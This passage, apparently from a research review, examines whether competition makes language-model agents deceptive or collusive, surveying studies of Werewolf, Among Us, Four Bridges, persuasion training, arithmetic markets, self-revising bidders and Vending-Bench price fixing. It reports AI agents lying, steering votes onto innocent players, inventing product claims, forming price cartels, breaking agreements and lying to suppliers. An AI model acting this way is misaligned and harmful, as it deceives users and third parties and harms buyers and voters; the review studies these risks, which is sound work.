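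Deception would be evidence of harm to group welfare if it made teammates distrust one another, led a group to make worse decisions about a shared problem, or carried over to games where honesty would be the better strategy.

### Does training on wins produce better manipulators?

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues reported in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (October 2026) that training small models on wins alone gave unstable results. In each of six games, the model in training controlled one player and fixed models controlled the rest. It received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. It was sometimes the deceiver and sometimes one of the players looking for one.

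In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended at about 0.38. In Avalon, it started at 0.23 and ended at 0.39, but averaged only 0.25. Training went best in Secret Hitler, where players elect governments and pass policies. The reward there averaged 0.61 and ended at 0.63. The other three games showed little lasting improvement.

Training on a single result at the end of a long conversation provides little information about which messages helped. A player can argue badly and still win because others make mistakes.

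Zhang and colleagues also trained models to win in one fixed Avalon role at a time. Only the Assassin, the evil role that relies most on reading other players, improved clearly. The Assassin can rescue a lost game by identifying Merlin, the good player who secretly knows who is evil. As it improved, the trained Assassin said less, giving short, agreeable replies during the missions and saving its effort for the final guess. The Minion, an evil role that depends more on persuasion and concealment, did not improve reliably.

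Rewards for specific skills worked better. Rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for guessing hidden roles from a transcript raised its accuracy from about 55 to 78 percent in Avalon and from 46 to 65 percent in Werewolf. Other models improved too, although Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSeek's Avalon curve as a placeholder for an unfinished run.

They also rewarded manipulation directly. In One Night Werewolf, the model played a Minion, who knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf's team wins. It picked an innocent player and earned a reward when the others voted for that player instead of the Werewolf. The table shows the gains from the first 20 training steps to the last 20, apparently in percentage points.

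| Model | Votes for the chosen target | Votes that spared the Werewolf | Wins for the Werewolf's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7 | +36.5 | +48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8 | +12.2 | +16.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8 | +3.4 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1 | +3.3 | +4.1 |

Four repeat runs with Qwen2.5-7B all improved its vote steering, by between 7.0 and 26.3.

These results are evidence against the assumption that training models to win reliably makes them better manipulators, at least for models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might learn to manipulate better from the same reward. Piche and colleagues' agent did learn to mislead a trading partner when it was rewarded only for its own points, but it received those points almost immediately after each lie. Developers can also produce manipulation without rewarding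 wins, by rewarding influence over other players' votes.

The largest gains in full games came from training the good side. One model controlled all the good players and earned rewards for inferring roles, influencing votes and reaching intermediate goals such as voting out a werewolf. Although winning was not rewarded, the good side's win rate rose from about 25 percent to nearly 100 percent in six-player Werewolf, and from about 10 percent to at least 95 percent with nine players. The trained model also won 72 to 96 percent of games against nine models it had not played against in training.

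In a blind evaluation, the trained players' games averaged 2.52 out of 5, up from 1.43 before training. Zhang and colleagues say people gave all the ratings, but they also mention an "evaluator model family", so a language model may have given some. They don't report an equivalent full-game test of trained werewolves.

Persuasion can also hurt the persuader's own side, though Zhang and colleagues saw this with only one of five models. Before any training, they prompted good-side Qwen3-4B agents to plan how to influence others, and the agents' win rate fell from 21 to 12 percent. The other four models won slightly more often with the same kind of prompt. When the prompt also asked the Qwen3-4B agents to work out whom they suspected, their win rate rose to 34 percent. A group can make worse decisions if its members become more persuasive without becoming better informed.

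### Is deception improving faster than detection?

The evidence conflicts, partly because researchers measure deception differently. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games of Among Us with 18 models and gave each model separate Elo ratings as an impostor and as a crewmate. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 were much better impostors than the others, but smaller and non-reasoning models played the crewmate role about as well as they did. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that advances in frontier models improve deception more than detection.

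However, both ratings depend on wins, and an impostor can win without changing anyone's beliefs, for example by killing at the right moment. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) therefore measured beliefs directly in 8,718 games with 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before and after each meeting, every agent estimated how likely each other player was to be an impostor.

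When models played against copies of themselves, suspicion of the impostors rose during meetings for every model, by an average of 0.5 to 17 percentage points. In games between different models, crewmates' win ratings correlated strongly with their skill at detection (0.81), but impostors' ratings correlated only weakly with their success at lowering suspicion (0.22). Larger models were better at detection but not at deception, the reverse of the earlier finding.

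Mirakhor's measure may understate deception. During a meeting, crewmates share what they saw, so suspicion of a real impostor could rise even if the impostor's lies limited the increase. The software also rejected messages that placed the speaker in a room it had not visited. This filter seems to have applied to impostors too, which would have prevented them from using the simplest kind of false alibi.

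In Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues' *LieCraft* (2026), which tested 12 models, those that were better at one of the two skills tended to be better at the other. Before each mission, five players choose whether to cooperate or secretly sabotage it, and they score points individually. The game has ten settings, including a hospital and an insurance company.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95 percent of the time and had the highest skill rating, 33.7. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 20 percent of the time and had the second-lowest rating, 21.8. Claude was also the most effective saboteur when it defected, so its frequent cooperation did not come from a lack of skill at sabotage.

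Olson and colleagues also tested open models whose trained tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often, but altered models were generally worse at achieving their goals. The alteration may have damaged their play in other ways, so this doesn't prove that defecting caused the worse results. Olson and colleagues compare individual success and choices of role, not the players' total points.

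### Does deception make groups decide worse?

A group can benefit from discussion even when one participant is lying. In *Hoodwinked* (2023), a text game with older models, players banished the killer in 55 percent of games with discussion and 33 percent without it. But more advanced models were more effective killers in 18 of 24 comparisons.

A game that assigns no agent to deceive is a better test of welfare. In Casey, Simeone and colleagues' *Four Bridges* (2026), four agents choose among three rooms with food and one "death room", and only one agent knows which room is deadly. An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points, two agents sharing get 1 each, and three or more get nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point.

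Under these payoffs, the highest possible total is 6 points, reached when two agents each have a food room to themselves and the other two share one. If one agent enters the death room and the others each have a food room to themselves, the total is 5. The group loses only 1 point, but the lowest individual payoff falls from 1 to −1. The informed agent can get 2 points in either case, but it is more likely to have to share if it is honest.

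Casey and colleagues tested eight recent models as the informed agent. The informed agent misled the others or withheld what it knew in 73 percent of games. The rate was 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100 percent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. In the prompt, the researchers asked all agents to maximize their own scores and described the informed agent's knowledge as secret, which probably encouraged silence.

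The informed agent gained little from deception. It had a food room to itself in 91 percent of all games, and that rate varied little with whether it was honest or deceptive. Its honesty didn't help the other agents much either. At least one of them entered the death room in 81 percent of the games in which the informed agent openly named that room, compared with 95 percent of the other games.

Distrust seems to explain much of this. Among agents that received an honest warning, 44 percent of those that openly doubted it entered the death room, compared with 21 percent of the others. When Casey and colleagues then told all the agents that one unnamed player knew the answer, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. In games where the informed agent was honest, the share in which someone entered the death room dropped from 88 percent to 0.4 percent.

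In a further experiment, individual success conflicted with the others' welfare. Casey and colleagues made Qwen3.6-27B more honest by adjusting its internal activity as it played. Without the adjustment, at least one of the other agents entered the death room in 92 percent of games. At the strongest setting, none did. But the informed agent had a food room to itself in only 27 percent of games, down from 80 percent. Part of that drop may have occurred because the other agents responded faster and could claim rooms first. The published results do not include total scores, so the group's net gain is unknown.

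### Does deception carry over to games where honesty pays?

The same model can be honest in one game and deceptive in another. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents announce their next moves and then act, over ten rounds. In Weakest Link, the reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, so honest announcements can help everyone coordinate. Claude Opus 4.6 always kept its word in that game, but it went against 62 percent of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where someone must make a sacrifice or everyone loses.

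Some models also became more honest with experience. In Weakest Link, Llama-4-Maverick broke 72 percent of its announcements at the start and 10 percent by the end, and GPT-5.2's rate fell from 57 to 11 percent.

Agents can break their word without hurting the group. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama and GPT-5.2 agents both did something other than what they had announced more than 96 percent of the time. Llama agents usually announced an expensive order and then chose a cheap one, and they earned 2.99 points each out of the 3.00 available when everyone orders cheaply. GPT-5.2 agents chose expensive meals and earned 2.00.

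*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports that 44 percent of agents' declared intentions were false even when the agents had no permission to lie. The false declarations include bluffs, in which an agent announces an attack it never makes.

None of these experiments trained a model to deceive in a hidden-role game and then tested it where honesty would be an advantage, so they leave open whether such training would make an agent less honest elsewhere. The hidden-role studies also measure wins, beliefs and votes, but not group welfare.

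### What happens when allies betray each other?

Alliance games give each player a private goal and a reason to work with others. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in private and their promises aren't binding. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that the game is zero-sum but that long-term trust can be critical to success. Because the game is zero-sum, betrayal can lower the allies' joint result but not the total for all players.

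According to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), language models broke 60 to 78 percent of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They kept promises of defence or neutrality more often. These rates measure how often alliances failed, but not how much the allies would have gained by keeping their promises.

Betrayal is even harder to avoid in So Long Sucker, a four-player game that only the last remaining player wins. *So Long Sucker* (2024) recounts that John Nash and three other game theorists created it in 1950. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* describes a 2026 experiment in which Gemini 3 Flash won 70 percent of the longest games against three other models. One of its methods was to offer to hold allies' chips in an "alliance bank" and then not return them.

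When four copies of Gemini 3 Flash played one another, they took turns instead, and each won about a quarter of the games. Their cooperation made the results more equal but could not raise the total number of wins, because every game has exactly one winner.

The closest thing to a measure of joint results comes from 605 games in which one person played against three models. The models together won 11.6 percent of these games, compared with the 75 percent expected if all four players had been equally likely to win. They aimed 86 percent of their eliminations at one another, more than the two thirds expected if they had picked opponents at random. The models may have lost some games because they targeted one another, but people may also have been better at the game. The reported numbers may not be fully reliable, since the 605 games with people and 146 among models add up to more than the stated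 total of 698.

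## Does competing for customers, votes and attention make agents less honest?

Competing for an audience can make agents less honest if the audience can't check their claims and there is no penalty for false claims. The people deceived in a market or an election are customers or voters, rather than opponents as in a hidden-role game, and their losses count towards group welfare even though they aren't competing.

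Suppose two sellers have 50 customers each. If one starts to exaggerate and attracts six of the other's customers, their combined sales stay the same. If the other then exaggerates too and wins six customers back, neither seller has gained anything, but more customers have bought something based on false information.

### Training on an audience's choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training models to win over an audience makes them less honest. The title alludes to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander about races to the bottom (Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*). El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, speeches for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. The prompts told the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source material.

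GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, each with a short biography. Each character read two messages based on the same source, wrote down its thoughts and chose one of the messages. The characters did not see the source.

El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two drafts and learns to produce the one that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. Text feedback adds a second task, predicting what the characters wrote about both drafts.

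Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o compared the messages with their sources and answered a yes-or-no question about each kind of harm. For sales pitches, it looked for conduct likely to count as unfair or deceptive in commerce. "Disinformation" meant any number or statistic missing from the source, even if it was true. GPT-4o agreed with human judgments on 88 of 100 sampled messages.

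El and Zou report that a 6.3 percent gain in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. On social media, 7.5 percent more engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so the trained seller won about 56.3 percent of the audience's choices. The increases in harm are relative to the starting rates below, which are percentages of messages.

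| Harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive marketing | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation, elections | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Populist language, elections | Qwen | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| | Llama | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation, social media | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
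| | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts, social media | Qwen | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| | Llama | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of Llama's pitches, or about three more in every thousand. This could easily be noise, because GPT-4o ran the check three times and the whole increase comes from one run. In the other two, it flagged 2.54 percent of pitches both before and after training. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much less likely to be noise, because the rate was at most 1.8 percent in the three checks before training and at least 4.6 percent in the three after.

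Two of the three headline comparisons also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3 percent sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which increased deceptive marketing by 5.7 percent rather than the headline 14.0. The 4.9 percent gain in votes comes from Llama with text feedback, but the 22.3 percent rise in disinformation comes from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points in votes. Both social media figures come from Qwen with text feedback.

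### When success rose without more harm

Harm rose after training in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and kind of harm. The two exceptions both involved Llama, whose social media posts contained less disinformation after training with either method.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more choices in every setting, but harm fell in 7 of the 20 combinations:

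- Disinformation on social media fell in every case except Qwen with text feedback.
- Encouragement of unsafe acts fell in every case except Llama with text feedback.
- Disinformation in elections fell for Qwen with rejection fine-tuning.

On social media, this audience chose Llama with rejection fine-tuning 55.1 percent of the time, while the model's disinformation fell by a quarter. Deceptive marketing and populist language increased in every combination with both audiences, although some of the increases in deceptive marketing were again small enough to be noise.

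Harm could also increase with little gain in success. With the first audience, rejection fine-tuning left Qwen's sales almost unchanged, at 50.1 percent of choices, but the share of its pitches that were deceptive rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent. Some of the harm may therefore come from the training process rather than the audience's preferences. El and Zou could have tested this by training a comparison model on randomly chosen drafts.

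As in the example of the two sellers, much of the advantage from training disappeared when both competitors had been trained. In elections, the two trained versions of Llama each won 54 to 55 percent of votes against the untrained model, but split the votes 51.6 to 48.4 against each other. Both versions included disinformation in 6.4 percent of their speeches, up from 5.1 percent before training.

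Real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches, choosing them 56.2 percent of the time in 925 comparisons of pitches by Llama before and after training with text feedback. But the test didn't examine whether false claims made the pitches more attractive. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, so training on their choices might do less harm.

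### Selection when no agent knows the rules

Buyers can also get worse service even when the agents aren't trained, if the market removes careful agents. Pilgrim and colleagues had agents solve arithmetic problems in a market that fined them for wrong answers. They also tested a market that charged agents for the length of their output.

Each run lasted 25 rounds and had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different prompts. Agents started with 1,000 units. In each round, they worked on a problem such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936) and received 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 units for a wrong answer, while the other charged them 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

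When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program removed that agent, and Claude created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. In a third condition without payments, the program removed two agents at random each round and picked random survivors to copy.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
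|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for length | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market that charged for length, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. If it had written 443 tokens, the final average in the market with fines, it would have gone bankrupt in the third. Only agents that wrote fewer than 100 tokens made a profit. By the end, prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

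Accuracy fell in this market because it is correlated with length, not because the market rewarded wrong answers. Claude solves long multiplications more reliably when it writes out the steps, so agents that write less make more mistakes. The correlation between length and accuracy was 0.82 across 1,751 agents. It was almost as strong without selection, at 0.78, so it came from the model and not from the market.

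This happened even though Pilgrim and colleagues told neither the agents nor the model rewriting the prompts how payment worked, and the agents had no memory or feedback. Some prompts happened to produce shorter answers, and agents with those prompts stayed solvent long enough for the program to copy them. In 8 of the 10 runs, all the final agents descended from a single original agent. The agents had no plan to cheat buyers, so reading their reasoning would not have revealed one.

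Accuracy rose in the condition without selection, although this could be chance. In the market that charged for length, accuracy fell 27 percentage points from the first round but ended 57 points below the condition without selection, so the fall alone may understate the effect of selection. In the market with fines, accuracy rose 57 points but ended only 27 points above the condition without selection.

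Buyers could not refuse wrong answers. They paid 2,000 units for 20 answers each round, even though the number of correct answers fell from about seven to two. If they had checked the answers and paid only for correct ones, agents that gave short but wrong answers would have gone bankrupt too. The result therefore applies best to work that buyers can't or don't check.

Buyers clearly lost, but buyers and sellers as a group may not have. If the charge for tokens reflects a real cost, each answer became 149 units cheaper to produce, while its chance of being correct fell by 27 percentage points. In that case, the group was worse off only if a correct answer was worth more than about 550 units.

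### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) let agents change their own instructions after seeing the results of a competition. Two agents bid for a job in each of 50 scenarios. Each agent knew its own true costs and abilities, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said.

In one scenario, a client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would charge $3,500 but take 21 days, and a senior developer would take 10 days but charge $6,500. Neither can honestly promise to meet both conditions.

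After a five-round session, one bidder learned whether it had won and why, then rewrote its instructions once. A separate GPT-4o agent compared the bidders' statements with their true profiles. The table shows the range across six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when the prompt didn't mention deception.

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a false claim | 84–94% | 90–98% |
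| Turns with a false claim | 36–64% | 48–78% |
| False claims per session | 3.0–3.6 | 3.4–3.9 |
| Contests won | 2–10% | 20–48% |

The agents were already misstating their abilities in most sessions, so rewriting strengthened an existing tendency. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but a single revision by one bidder can't show that the strategy would remain stable if the other bidders adapted too.

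The rise in contests won is hard to interpret. The figures from before rewriting are identical to those from a test in which each bidder made only one proposal. In that test, the two bidders' reported win rates add up to at most 12 percent, even though the client was told to choose one of them.

In a smaller test with ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues advised some agents not to lie, warning that being caught would ruin their reputation. Gemini then won every contest, but it still made many false claims. It made them in about 40 percent of its turns, compared with 82 percent when it revised its instructions without advice, but it made more of them per session (more than five, compared with about four). Its reputation was also never at risk, because the client couldn't check claims and the winner never had to do the job.

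Agents that had been encouraged to deceive did better in nine unfamiliar scenarios than those advised to be honest. Gemini and Qwen both won all nine after being encouraged to deceive, while Qwen won 67 percent after being advised to be honest. With so few scenarios, this is weak evidence for Ying and colleagues' conclusion that deception transfers better than honesty.

### Where an inspector could find the problem

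Training, selection and self-revision leave different traces, so a company would need different checks to catch the harm.

| | What changes | What the agent knows about its results | What an inspector could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | the model itself | need not know anything | its messages, compared with the facts |
| Selection | which prompts remain in use | nothing, in the arithmetic market | its prompt and the accuracy of its answers |
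| Self-revision | the agent's own instructions | whether it won and the client's feedback | its revised instructions and written reflections |

Self-revision is the easiest to detect from text. When Ying and colleagues asked agents to assess their own statements, those that had revised their instructions without advice, or with advice to be honest, recognized every deception. Among agents encouraged to deceive when revising, Gemini recognized 67 percent of its deceptions and Qwen 70 percent. Selection leaves prompts that people can read, but an instruction to answer briefly looks harmless unless someone also checks the answers. Training may leave the prompt unchanged. In El and Zou's experiment, the prompt still told agents to stay faithful to the source.

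### Is competition to blame, or the reward?

Much of the harm could come from rewarding agents for approval or low cost, with or without competitors. El and Zou blame market competition, but their training only compared two drafts by the same model. A company with no competitors could train its model for approval in the same way.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* that a model can become less honest without a rival. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical criminal trials with no defence lawyer, rewarding them almost entirely for how far they moved a simulated juror towards conviction. When the juror initially put the chance of guilt at only 10 percent, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

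Training also made the models worse at recognizing fabricated claims when asked about them directly. Sound logical arguments were also associated with greater persuasion, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrications. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also reports that changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate, although 81 percent of their claims were still rated accurate.

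Competition doesn't always favour dishonesty, either. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market with fines, unsuccessful agents also went bankrupt, yet the agents became more accurate. In Yang, Wang and colleagues' *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), competing merchants invented product features in 63 to 80 percent of listings despite instructions to be honest. They still competed but invented far fewer when complaints lowered their ratings and sales, and a note prompted them to reconsider their behaviour after each drop in their rating.

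Competition can even protect users. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves that a user who consults several biased AI models can sometimes do as well as they would with a single model that fully shares their interests. According to *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), this works if the user's interests equal a weighted sum of the model providers' interests, with no negative weights.

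For example, suppose one adviser values product quality plus sales of brand X, while another values quality minus sales of brand X. Adding their interests cancels the bias and leaves only quality. This doesn't work for two bidders who care only about being chosen, because neither cares how good the client's choice is.

The reward therefore seems to determine whether success requires honesty, while competition makes that reward harder to ignore. A seller without rivals might accept lower sales to stay honest, but a careful agent in the market that charged for length would soon go bankrupt. How much harm competition adds is still unclear, because none of these experiments trained the same model for the same reward both with and without a rival. Removing competition could also hurt buyers by making it easier for sellers to keep prices high.

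## When is cooperation among agents itself the harm?

Cooperation among agents does harm when outsiders lose more than the agents gain. Two sellers who refrain from undercutting each other are cooperating, as are players who contribute to a common pot, but the sellers' extra earnings come from buyers.

Suppose two sellers offer identical bottles of water that cost them $1 each. Sixty buyers would pay up to $4 for a bottle, and another 40 would pay up to $2.50. Each seller charges either $2 or $3. Buyers go to the cheaper seller, and sellers with equal prices split the sales.

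| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2 | 50 | 50 | 140 | 240 |
| A charges $2, B charges $3 | 100 | 0 | 140 | 240 |
| Both charge $3 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |

The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by charging $2, whatever the other charges, but both earn more if both charge $3 than if both charge $2. Moving from $2 to $3 together raises the sellers' total from 100 to 120, but lowers the total for sellers and buyers combined from 240 to 180.

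At the higher price, 60 buyers pay $1 more each, which moves $60 to the sellers. The other 40 stop buying, so they lose 50 cents each and the sellers lose $1 of profit on each missing sale. These losses also total $60, but nobody gains a matching amount. If all 100 buyers had been willing to pay $4, the higher price would only have moved money from buyers to sellers.

Reciprocity can keep the price high. A seller that undercuts its rival gains 40 in that round, but if the rival then charges $2 in every later round, the seller that undercut loses 10 in each of them. Undercutting therefore doesn't pay if more than four rounds remain.

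### High prices without any communication

Language model agents can keep prices high without sending each other messages. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports the first experiments on this, in which two GPT-4 agents each set one seller's price for 300 periods. After each period, an agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next decision. The prompt instructed each agent to maximize its user's long-run profit. It did not suggest avoiding price wars or reveal that the competitor was a computer program.

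Economists compare such prices with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. At the monopoly price, the sellers' combined profit is as high as possible. These are $2 and $3 in the water example. In Fish and colleagues' market, with a production cost of 1 and prices p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells this many units:

100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

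The final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. The products differ slightly, so a seller that charges more than its rival keeps some of its customers.

With this formula, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Charging the monopoly price instead of the competitive one raises the sellers' combined profit from 44.6 to 67.5 per period. By the standard welfare formula for this kind of demand, the buyers' gain falls from 71.5 to 32.7, so the total for sellers and buyers drops by about 16.

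Fish and colleagues tried two prompts, with 21 runs each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One warned against actions that "undermine profitability", while the other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. The first led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to combined profits close to the maximum. When asked, agents with the first prompt also stated that lower prices sell more. A business owner could easily write either prompt without intending to affect competition.

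Concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. It is less clear how much this concern raised prices in ordinary runs, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices over several periods, much like the retaliation in the water example. Fish and colleagues later repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, set to high reasoning effort, and again found prices above the competitive level.

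### Identical products and more sellers

Identical products make high prices harder to sustain, because a seller that charges a cent less takes the whole market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that agents modelled on those of Fish and colleagues kept prices high even with identical products, where standard learning algorithms often settle at the competitive price. Other agent designs were less stable. The paper avoids the word "collusion" because it has a specific meaning in competition law, but buyers pay the same high price whether or not the sellers agreed on it.

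Additional sellers should also make undercutting more tempting. In the water example with two sellers, permanent retaliation deters undercutting only if more than four rounds remain. That threshold rises to nine rounds with three sellers and 19 with five, because each seller's share of the high-price profit shrinks while an undercutter still takes every sale.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found a similar but uneven pattern. Two agents that valued future profits highly set prices about 22 percent above the competitive level. Three such agents took longer but reached 36 percent, while four reached only 11 percent and five reached 3 percent. The increase from two to three agents may be partly due to a lower competitive price with three sellers.

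Prices stayed near the competitive level when language model agents faced Q-learning agents, which use an older method to learn by trial and error which price earns the most in each situation. Q-learning agents can learn to keep prices high among themselves after long training, but here they didn't respond to the language model agents' attempts to coordinate. A market with several kinds of pricing software may therefore be safer for buyers than one where every seller uses the same kind.

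A firm may not want to replace an agent that keeps prices high. In a meta-game like the one Smithline and colleagues used for bargaining, *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) compared six pricing strategies generated by GPT-5 mini. For two of them, if both firms used the same strategy, neither could gain by switching to any of the other five. Both strategies earned close to the profits of perfect collusion. The smaller GPT-5 nano mostly went straight to the competitive price, so the weaker model would have served buyers better. But the agents could choose among only four prices, which ruled out small price cuts.

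Sellers can also avoid competition by specializing. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several goods divided the market among themselves.

### An optimizer that works for both sellers

*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested whether automatic prompt rewriting would strengthen coordination. Two GPT-5.2 agents sold competing products for 30 periods in each of four markets. They could not communicate, and the prompt told each to maximize its own user's profit. After each round of markets, another model read both agents' records and revised the instructions they shared, aiming to raise their combined profit. Tian forbade this model to name specific prices or use the instructions as a secret channel.

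The agents set prices above the competitive level before any revisions. After three revisions, their combined profit had not changed significantly, but their prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to what it would earn under a monopoly. The agents behaved similarly in four new markets.

Some of the revised advice resembles coordination. One version told agents to "ratchet" their prices upward when a competitor's prices rose, while keeping a stable gap. The final version also recommended pricing clearly below the leading seller, which two sellers can't both do. Since combined profit did not rise significantly, buyers may have been no worse off than before the revisions. The optimizer also worked for both sellers at once, so the experiment does not test individual success.

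### Price agreements in Vending-Bench

Agents that can message one another sometimes openly agree on prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, created *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and tries to end with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

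Models differ greatly in how readily they fix prices. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started every price agreement in five Arena games. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations, while GPT-5.5 accepted none. In other business simulations by the company, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. In one game, Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

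An agent may break a price agreement that it proposed itself. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Sizov, 2026) reports that Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol asked the simulated management to penalize Opus.

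The sellers agreed on a minimum price 43 percent above the $1.50 they paid for each bottle. With identical drinks and unlimited undercutting, competition would push the price down towards $1.50, but we can't work out the monopoly price from these figures. When Sol broke the agreement, buyers at first saved only a cent a bottle, so the betrayal mostly moved sales from one seller to another.

A newer model can collude less than its predecessor. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while its successor Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times and never took part. The three models in the title competed in four games, and none of them colluded. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

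Models evidently didn't need to fix prices to win, and Fable 5 finished last of the three models in its games. These results can't show whether collusion raised or lowered a model's earnings, because the models also differed in other skills. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, so it was not honest in general.

*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, describes auctions in which the three buyers and three sellers were all language model agents. Every model tested used the message channel to agree on price floors and enforce them.

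### Cooperate with whom?

Training an agent to cooperate with whomever it meets can help in a public goods game and cause harm in a market. Piche and colleagues got agents to share efficiently by rewarding them for the two players' combined score. In the water example, the same reward would favour charging $3, because the two sellers' total is then 120 instead of 100. An agent trained to reciprocate could also keep the price high by punishing a rival that lowered its price.

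The sellers' payoffs don't show whether their cooperation harms outsiders. Without the story, the water example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 60 if both cooperate and 50 if both defect, and an agent can't tell from those numbers that there are buyers. Researchers who remove a game's names and story therefore also remove the information an agent would need to notice outsiders.

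Rewarding relative payoff prevents cooperation in a public goods game, but in a market it would protect buyers. A seller that cares only about finishing ahead of its rival gains nothing from a shared high price, while undercutting puts it 100 ahead.

Developers could instead train agents to cooperate in general but refuse to fix prices with competitors. This would help in a setting like Vending-Bench, where agents make explicit proposals, but would help less in Fish and colleagues' market, where there was no agreement to refuse.

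### Counting everyone affected

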